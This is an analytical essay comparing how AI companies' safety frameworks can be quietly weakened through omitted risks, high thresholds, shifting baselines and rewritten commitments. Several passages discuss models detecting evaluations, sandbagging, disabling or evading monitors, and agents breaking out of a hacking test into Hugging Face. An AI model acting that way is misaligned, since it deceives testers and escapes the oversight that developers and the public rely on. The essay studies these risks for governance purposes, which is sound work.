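A company can report truthfully on its models and still escape a commitment without openly breaking it. It can leave an inconvenient danger off its list, set the threshold so high that no model reaches it, build a model that does well only on the test, or rewrite the commitment when it becomes hard to keep. Companies often have respectable reasons for such choices, and outsiders can rarely prove a bad motive. But outsiders can compare how easily a company could make each one and how much protection would be lost.

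### Leaving a danger off the list

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered persuasion. A model would reach the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, but left persuasion off that list.

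OpenAI said that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that remain: rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Most of these deal with what models say and what customers do. The framework no longer requires OpenAI to find out before release whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last.

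OpenAI's decision has some merit, because persuasive ability can do good. Fortune (2025), reporting on criticism of the change, noted that researchers at Cornell and MIT had used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many everyday persuasion problems, but not that it should have to deal with a model at the old Critical level. He objects particularly to OpenAI's rule that a harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Mass manipulation might seem reversible but never be reversed, because the people who would have to undo it had been persuaded not to.

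OpenAI's framework uses capability thresholds, but OpenAI removed persuasion from it by applying a test about outcomes. This kind of gaming is therefore a bigger problem for commitments that start from forbidden events. Manipulation would probably do its damage gradually, across millions of people, without a single catastrophic event. A company can set a capability threshold for persuasion before anyone agrees on which disaster it might cause, as Google has done on an exploratory basis.

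A company can easily shorten a list of forbidden outcomes or dangerous capabilities if it writes the list itself. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation regardless of how they define severe harm. But OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Setting the bar too high

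Meta has changed its thresholds, mostly making them easier for a model to reach. Meta (2025) based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but by April 2026 Meta was asking whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling any of them | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
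| Critical rating | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Further development could substantially contribute, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| Consequence of a critical rating | Stop development | Develop with safeguards, if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Network in the first cyber scenario | Fully patched, with state-of-the-art security | Security typical of that kind of network |
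| Comparison for "net new" outcomes | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |

The word "uniquely" favors the developer. If criminals could carry out the same attack with either of two models, neither uniquely enables it. As more companies sell a dangerous capability, it becomes harder to say that any one of them is responsible. The 2025 version limited this problem by also covering significant uplift, which was enough for a high rating and barred Meta from releasing the model until it had reduced the risk. But only a unique contribution could require Meta to stop development.

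Half of the 2026 definition of a critical model still uses the word "unique". The word matters less than it did, because a model can now also count as critical if it makes a large contribution that isn't unique.

The 2025 version also let Meta change the threshold after a model had reached it. If a model enabled a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. This is reasonable as analysis, because a hacker who has broken into a network may still be far from causing mass casualties, but it makes the commitment weak because there is nearly always another barrier to find. Meta's 2026 rules for critical models leave this step out.

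Companies can set capability thresholds too high as well. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three generations of models would pass before the company knew it had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's other test, an AI agent that does research better than any human, should give an earlier warning, but that threshold is also very high.

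Outcome commitments are easier to game through their wording, because they have to specify how much a model contributed to an event that also depended on attackers, defenders and luck. A capability threshold only has to describe what the model can do. With a threshold such as "find unknown flaws in many hardened systems", people could argue about what "many" means, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a different model would have done just as well.

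### Counting rivals' models in the baseline

Koessler and colleagues' worry about baselines, that each developer can excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, grows with every release. Suppose several developers take turns releasing models, and each new model makes a certain attack 20% more likely to succeed than the best model already on sale. None of them would exceed a limit that allowed a 50% increase over the models already available. Measured against a world without any of these models, the third release would exceed it, and the tenth would make the attack about six times as likely to succeed:

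after three releases: 1.2³ ≈ 1.7

after ten releases: 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Meta's original "net new" criterion had a similar weakness. An outcome belonged on the list only if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", and Meta said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria. Once a rival's model made an attack possible, the attack was arguably no longer new, so Meta could have removed it from the list just as it became a real danger. The 2026 wording prevents this by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison.

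Other companies use a fixed year as the baseline. OpenAI compares the help its models give to novices with the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. These baselines don't rise when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Such a release may still reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires, though not its model's risk rating, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

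Comparing a new model's risk with that of models already available can be useful when deciding whether to release it. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help, holding back a second one prevents very little harm. But the baseline moves as more models are released, which conceals how much danger they have added together. Regulators need to know that total too, so companies could publish it alongside the risk added by each new model.

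### Doing well only on the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of passing a known test by detecting it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The cars ran their full pollution controls during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had come across the problem by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

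Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. This could happen because training rewards good behaviour in settings that often resemble tests. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. This makes good test results harder to trust, even if it doesn't mean that a model will deceive its testers.

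All three developers compared here take the problem seriously. Meta's list of abilities that could lead to a loss of control includes evaluation awareness and selectively changing behaviour during tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If the company finds sandbagging, it plans either to use testing methods that overcome it or to assume that the model's capabilities match a cautious upper estimate.

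Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during testing, is most damaging to capability thresholds, because the model can score below the threshold. Behavioural limits have the opposite problem, because a model may behave better in the test than it will later. Commitments that forbid outcomes are also exposed to both problems. Nobody can fake the absence of an epidemic, but a developer that wants to prevent one still has to test its model beforehand, and Meta, which defines its limits by outcomes, uses much the same tests as everyone else.

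Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in normal use, which was possible because every car emitted some pollution on every journey. Developers can similarly monitor how their models behave when real customers and staff use them, but this works only for behaviour common enough to observe, so they can't rely on it for catastrophes.

Secret or changing tests are another defence against gaming. Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance, and Meta has no fixed set either. This makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test, but easier for a company to choose a flattering test after seeing the results. An outside tester could commit to the questions in advance while keeping them secret from the developer.

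### Rewriting the commitment when it becomes expensive

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and grades its own progress toward them.

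On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, the company's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered similar issues without being required to.

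Anthropic had made smaller changes under pressure before. In 2024, after finishing a set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month its stricter security standard first took effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question. Both changes made the policy easier to satisfy, though their justifications are plausible.

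*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains why Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defends it. He argues that if one careful company slows down while others carry on, less careful companies take the lead and the world may end up no safer. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced the company to pause. Some of the security the policy seemed to require, such as protection against the most capable governments, isn't currently achievable. Karnofsky also thinks companies know too little about the future to choose good binding commitments years ahead.

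Williams and Freund at first worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. A report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway would attract less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible sign of danger. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they decided that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and then invoking an exception. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

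In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz also prefers an open change to a quiet breach, but he still considers it a broken promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but its staff had used the policy to answer critics. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and later explained that he had meant that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. People chose jobs and supported the company partly because of such assurances. Mowshowitz now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent.

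Events since then offer some support for Karnofsky's argument about incentives. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US regulators it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had just judged to fall short. Under the old policy, the admission might have forced a pause. But it was not especially early, since five days before, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

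Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if the company ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time. This pause is only a few days old and covers only general release, so it doesn't show whether he was wrong. But Anthropic did hold back models nine months after dropping its commitment to do so, which suggests that a policy's text is a poor guide to what a company will do.

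The public goals have had mixed value as a replacement. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal system that found ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027, and declared it done in October 2026 after comparing the system with several months of bounty results. The goal was specific enough to fail, unlike "acceptable levels", but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that the system had passed.

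### Commitments that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies with exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's exception was narrow in 2023 and grew wider in 2024. The 2026 rewrite then reversed it.

| Policy | What competitors would have to do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Create an extreme emergency, for example by scaling so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its own restrictions |
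| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and must announce it and remain more protective than the rival |
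| Anthropic, 2026 | All show strong evidence that they can contain catastrophic risk | Must match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary |

The last row applies only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. If even one competitor has a safeguard that works much better than Anthropic's and costs no more, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It separately promises to delay when it has a clear lead, but only while it keeps that lead.

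OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and it can't make the change in secret. OpenAI must also remain "more protective" than the rival, but that minimum depends on the least careful major developer. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with only slightly more.

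Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the strongest matching commitment applies only if the company has strong evidence about all of its competitors, so a single careless or secretive rival is enough to keep it from applying. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met. Doubt about rivals therefore keeps the commitment from applying, whereas it favoured safety under the 2024 policy, which began with strong safeguards and allowed an exception.

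A company can add these clauses to a ban on an outcome as easily as to a capability threshold, but they fit more awkwardly with a red line in the strict sense. Few people would accept "we will not help anyone start an epidemic unless a competitor does", although in practice a company could end up in a similar position by lowering its safeguards to keep up with competitors.

### Whether an outcome would have held better

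Meta's framework gives a rough comparison, because Meta kept its outcomes while Anthropic rewrote its thresholds. Meta's commitments also changed. The bar for a critical rating became easier to reach, but that rating no longer requires Meta to stop development. Under competitive pressure, both companies kept naming the danger but reduced what they would have to give up because of it.

Anthropic's history also counts against the idea that commitments about outcomes hold up better. It abandoned its promise to keep the risk of catastrophic harm below an acceptable level, which was the part of its policy closest to a forbidden outcome. It kept, as a unilateral commitment, a set of named protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as filters and access controls. Those protections probably survived more because they were already in place and affordable than because of how Anthropic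 had worded them.

A simple prohibition on catastrophe would have remained unchanged through February 2026, but only because no AI-assisted catastrophe had happened and keeping the promise required no action. Once a company adds tests and a duty to stop, an outcome commitment becomes as burdensome as a capability threshold, and the company has the same reasons to weaken it.

One advantage of forbidding outcomes is that a company would be embarrassed to drop the commitment. Anthropic could adjust its definition of automated research in July 2026 with an explanation that few people outside the field would follow. A company that removed "an attack that kills thousands" from its list would have to explain itself to everyone. The company would be more likely to keep the wording and change what counts as a contribution, a baseline or an acceptable risk, so those definitions need as much protection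 as the outcome itself.

For now, the companies control the definitions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, but Anthropic deals with that law in documents separate from the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a general pause in AI development but now calls for laws on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of progress. Williams and Freund had argued that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation. If a company can't keep its promises because of its competitors, a rule that binds them all would remove that excuse, provided no company could rewrite it alone.

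## Harms that nobody listed

Even a rule that no company could rewrite would protect people only from the dangers its drafters had thought of. They may have listed a harm but expected it to happen in a different way. Other harms may be of a kind nobody has seen before, or may build up over years with no single event for a rule to forbid.

| What the list lacks | Illustration | Would a list of outcomes catch it? | Would a list of capabilities catch it? |
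|---|---|---|---|
| The route | Criminals empty bank accounts by breaking encryption instead of hacking software | Yes on paper, if the outcome is a size of loss, but testers still need a scenario | Only if someone had written down the skill, or the model had crossed another threshold |
| The kind of harm | A developer can no longer direct its AI systems or shut them down | Only after people have died or lost property | Only through abilities that many harms require, such as evading monitors |
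| A single event | Staff slowly lose the skill to check an AI's decisions | Not if the harm has to come from one incident | Partly. Testers can measure persuasion before release, but not the effect of years of dependence |

### A known harm by a new route

A ban on an outcome defined only by deaths or losses covers every way of causing them. If a company promises that no attack made possible by its model will cause a billion dollars of damage, such an attack breaks the promise whether it uses malware, a cloned voice or a method that nobody has invented yet. A capability threshold such as "can break into a well-defended corporate network" wouldn't cover the cloned-voice attack.

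Before release, though, the company needs scenarios to test. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to find theirs. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to apply them on a large scale. Analysts start with an event they fear, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. This works because engineers know what a reactor is made of and roughly how each part fails. Engineers have no such inventory for a general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts at least share a catalogue of attack steps. No equivalent catalogue exists for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control.

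Jackson and colleagues also describe a more systematic way to search for harms. Assessors go through categories covering what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from familiar attacks. They trace paths forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from the possible harms, and they consider what could go wrong through incompetence as well as skill. This makes it harder to overlook a whole category, although someone still has to recognise the dangerous path.

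### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time without a secret key. Similar mathematics lets a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. Depending on the weakness, an attacker might read private messages or forge updates without finding any mistake in the software.

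The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards. They also haven't revealed whether the findings weaken or completely break the mathematical assumptions behind those standards. These findings are separate from Anthropic's published papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms.

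Outsiders therefore can't tell how close these findings come to a catastrophe. They can still ask whether the companies' published limits would cover a model that broke widely used encryption.

| Published limit | Would it cover such a model? |
|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1: make it much easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The outcome would. The scenario describes breaking into a network, and the example skills are intrusion, phishing, malware and network mapping |
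| Meta, Cyber 2: find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software | Doubtful, because a program can follow a flawed standard perfectly |
| OpenAI, High: automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Probably, if the model could use the weakness in a real attack |
| OpenAI, Critical: exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | Only if the model could also turn the mathematics into working attacks without help |
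| Google, Critical: help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | Yes in principle |
| Anthropic | No, because it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks |

None of these limits mentions cryptography. The broadest ones cover it best but are the hardest to turn into a test. Meta's Cyber 1 outcome, as written, covers a broken cipher, but a tester who followed the scenario listed under it would be looking for something else.

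Capability thresholds can also protect people indirectly, because the precautions they trigger apply to the whole model. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for its skill at exploiting browsers and operating systems. If a model with that rating later turned out to be good at breaking codes, it would already be under OpenAI's strictest security. This may have happened here, but the companies haven't identified the models and didn't mention any threshold in their statement.

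The two companies found the weaknesses because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, even though neither has published a threshold for those abilities. That is reassuring about both companies, but the testing was voluntary, and a company that tested only for its published thresholds might have missed the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company might have taken most of these steps after a model crossed a capability threshold. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how long the models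 were in use before the extra safeguards were in place.

Both companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This is closer to the Idaho laboratory's float switch, because it removes the weakness whether or not an attacker has a capable model. It protects only the systems that have moved, so banks, hospitals and governments will have to move theirs too.

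A ban on models that can break encryption might have discouraged researchers from looking for its weaknesses. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that argument, and CyberScoop reports that they were responding to calls to restrict American AI companies' work on cryptography. It is still a good argument here, because the weaknesses existed before any model found them and a less careful laboratory could find them too.

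### Meta's outcomes for loss of control

A new kind of harm is harder to plan for than a new route, because nobody knows what the outcome would look like. For loss of control, Meta therefore doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. It then names two failures that could lead there:

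- **Loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment.** AI development might speed up so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them, or a model's behaviour in tests might consistently fail to predict its behaviour in use.
- **Loss of the ability to monitor a model in operation.** The model might disable its monitors, or change its behaviour so that they don't notice what it is doing.

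Meta's reasoning is similar to the Idaho laboratory's search for choke points. An uncontrolled AI could do many things, but to do most of them it would first have to get past the same few controls.

Meta tests for these failures in two stages. It begins with fairly simple abilities, such as consistently finishing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or completing a main task while pursuing a conflicting side task. A model that passes any of these checkpoints faces harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, or recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour without being caught. If Meta can't rule out with reasonable confidence that a model can evade detection, it treats the model as having that ability.

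These outcomes are partway between a forbidden outcome and a capability threshold. Like a forbidden outcome, each describes a state of affairs that depends on the company as well as the model. If Meta dismissed half of its testers, it would be closer to losing the ability to evaluate its models, but a capability threshold wouldn't reflect that because no model had changed. Like a dangerous capability, the failure comes before any injury, so testers can look for warning signs in time. Because the outcome is the failure itself, it covers whatever an AI might do afterwards, including things nobody has imagined.

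The drawback is that Meta has to assume catastrophe would eventually follow. It states this assumption openly and justifies it by arguing that nobody can realistically expect an AI system always to behave as intended. Readers who reject the assumption have little reason to treat the two failures as catastrophic. The first failure also doesn't fit Meta's criteria for a catastrophic outcome well, since a company that can't evaluate a model can decline to release it. The failure becomes irreversible only if the company or its competitors won't wait.

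It is also unclear when an ability to evaluate is "lost". Anthropic's slower biology studies have sometimes finished only after more powerful models were available, which is a mild version of what Meta fears. Meta does offer a measure of accelerating progress. Over 18 months, in each of several fields, models would have to reach the top of at least two of the latest benchmarks within six months of their publication. Outsiders could check most of that, because many benchmarks are public.

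Meta's example limits on a model's tendencies are less demanding. Once a model passes certain checkpoints, Meta expects at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. The second figure appears to be a rate of bad behaviour. If so, a model could misbehave in half the cases and still meet the limit.

### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI deals with several of the same dangers through "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for a threshold. It promises to study how each could cause harm, develop ways to measure it and publish summaries where feasible. The 2025 framework had five: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing worse on tests, surviving and replicating without help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

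Some of these categories can still affect a release. If a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked area and also tends to undermine safeguards, perhaps by planting flaws in their code, OpenAI may require evidence that the safeguards would still work. For a model that could replicate and acquire resources by itself, the only response OpenAI lists is to make the category a tracked one. Until then, a model could have this ability without triggering any new precaution.

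Meta treats evading monitors as a separate route to a catastrophic outcome, while OpenAI treats it as a reason to strengthen the safeguards against another danger. So a model that was good at evasion but had no capability that OpenAI rates High could get a high rating from Meta without prompting OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. This difference has mattered less since February 2026, when OpenAI began treating models as High in cybersecurity.

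OpenAI's Critical level seems better suited to unknown harms, since it is meant for new ways of causing severe harm with "no ready precedent". But it applies only to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It would cover an expert who used a model to create an unprecedented virus, but not an equally unprecedented danger in another field unless OpenAI first added that field to its list. The self-improvement threshold fills part of this gap, because it is meant to catch acceleration that could produce unfamiliar dangers faster than OpenAI can identify them.

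### Harms that build up slowly

Meta and OpenAI both track a harm in their frameworks only if it is "instantaneous or irremediable", so they could include a slow harm that nobody could reverse. But while a harm is building up, people can usually think of a remedy, and by the time the remedies have failed, it is too late to prevent the harm. For example, Mowshowitz objected to dropping persuasion because people under its influence might never try to undo it.

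Another harm comes from Meta's list of "emerging" outcomes, which it is studying but doesn't yet use to rate models. Organisations could depend on AI so heavily that it produces more than their staff can check. Staff who leave the checking to AI lose the skill, and eventually can't step in when a system malfunctions. Meta notes that this could happen gradually and without anyone intending it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model leads a bank's reviewers to lose 3% of their remaining ability to catch serious errors. With four new models a year, the share of their original ability left after five years would be

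0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The reviewers would catch only about half the errors they used to. No single release would have looked alarming, and a company that compared each model only with the one before it would have approved all twenty.

There are good reasons to leave such harms out of a frontier safety framework. Under one, a company can mainly delay or restrict a model, which is a poor remedy for dependence on dozens of products from different companies. Slow harms also give governments time to notice and respond. Meta wants criteria that let it base its decisions on evidence, but testers can't observe five years of use before a release. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. If a framework covered every serious social problem, the work on pandemics might suffer.

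But leaving out slow harms is safe only if another process handles them. Meta assigns them to "other safety and integrity processes" and says its final release decisions may consider other factors, but it doesn't commit to holding a model back at any level of gradual harm. It also considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, and accepts that both benefits and risks emerge gradually. Under the framework, a cure that takes ten years to arrive can therefore count in a model's favour, even though a catastrophe that takes as long may not count against it.

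The exclusion is reasonable for tests before release, but companies and regulators could set limits on slow harms that apply afterwards. For instance, a bank could test its staff each year by asking them to find errors planted in a sample of AI decisions, without using AI themselves. If they found fewer than an agreed share, the bank would have to reduce its reliance on the system until they improved. Like Meta's loss-of-control outcomes, this limit would be based on a failing control instead of a final disaster. It would also cover gradual harms, which fall outside the state laws' definition of catastrophe because that definition requires a single incident. The weakness is that someone has to choose which skills to protect, so the drill could miss others.

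### Default rules

A default rule applies unless someone can show that it is unnecessary, so nobody has to name the danger first. Meta has a version of this in its critical rating, which it explains as including "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Companies normally act once they have evidence of a danger, but here not knowing how bad the danger might be is itself a reason to act. Meta would then continue development only after completing its risk assessments and reducing the risk to moderate or lower. Taken literally, this would stop the work, since nobody can complete an assessment of a risk they can't bound.

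The clause may be narrower than it looks, though. It doesn't appear in Meta's table of ratings, and it is part of a sentence about models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a strict reading, a danger outside every scenario wouldn't count, which would defeat the clause's purpose. On a broad reading, every frontier model could be critical, because nobody can yet reliably bound the catastrophic risk from any of them. In practice, the rule depends on what Meta considers "adequately" bounded.

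Meta doesn't specify what evidence would trigger the clause, but its procedures suggest some possibilities. Meta predicts each model's performance from a "reference class" of comparable models, so a large, unexplained departure from the prediction would be a warning. A dangerous skill that kept improving as testers put in more effort would be another, because the testers would not yet have found its upper limit. A third would be a result that specialists had thought out of reach, such as a break in a widely used cipher. Meta could commit in advance to treating a model as critical after any of these, at least until it understood what had happened.

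OpenAI reversed the burden of proof in a similar way in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That uncertainty concerned a danger already on its list. The changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in are closer to a default rule for unlisted dangers. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which fell outside both categories. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations with tools. It has also designed its networks so that compromising one task isn't enough to reach the internet.

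The isolation works even if nobody predicts what a model will try to do. The monitoring is less general because the monitors look for particular acts, including unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that found a weakness in encryption while solving an assigned mathematics problem would be doing none of these.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for a broader rule that would require developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Because the rule covers every such run, nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

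The developer would still have to state which dangers it had considered, but a reviewer who thought of another could send the documentation back, and the run would wait until the developer answered. Under a capability threshold, work normally continues until someone shows that the model may have crossed it. The advantage over a threshold disappears if the reviewer cannot hold up the run.

Who decides matters even more for unlisted dangers than for listed ones, because there is no agreed definition to hold the decision-makers to. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report dangers confidentially, but the reports would go to its internal governance team and the two executives who rate its models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may consult independent experts but doesn't have to.

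The cryptography findings suggest another arrangement, in which a company must notify a public body within days of any discovery whose consequences it can't bound, and that body decides whether the work should pause. Governments have deep expertise in codebreaking but might have much less in whatever field the next surprise comes from. They also have their own interests. The National Security Agency, which urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on December 2, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret.
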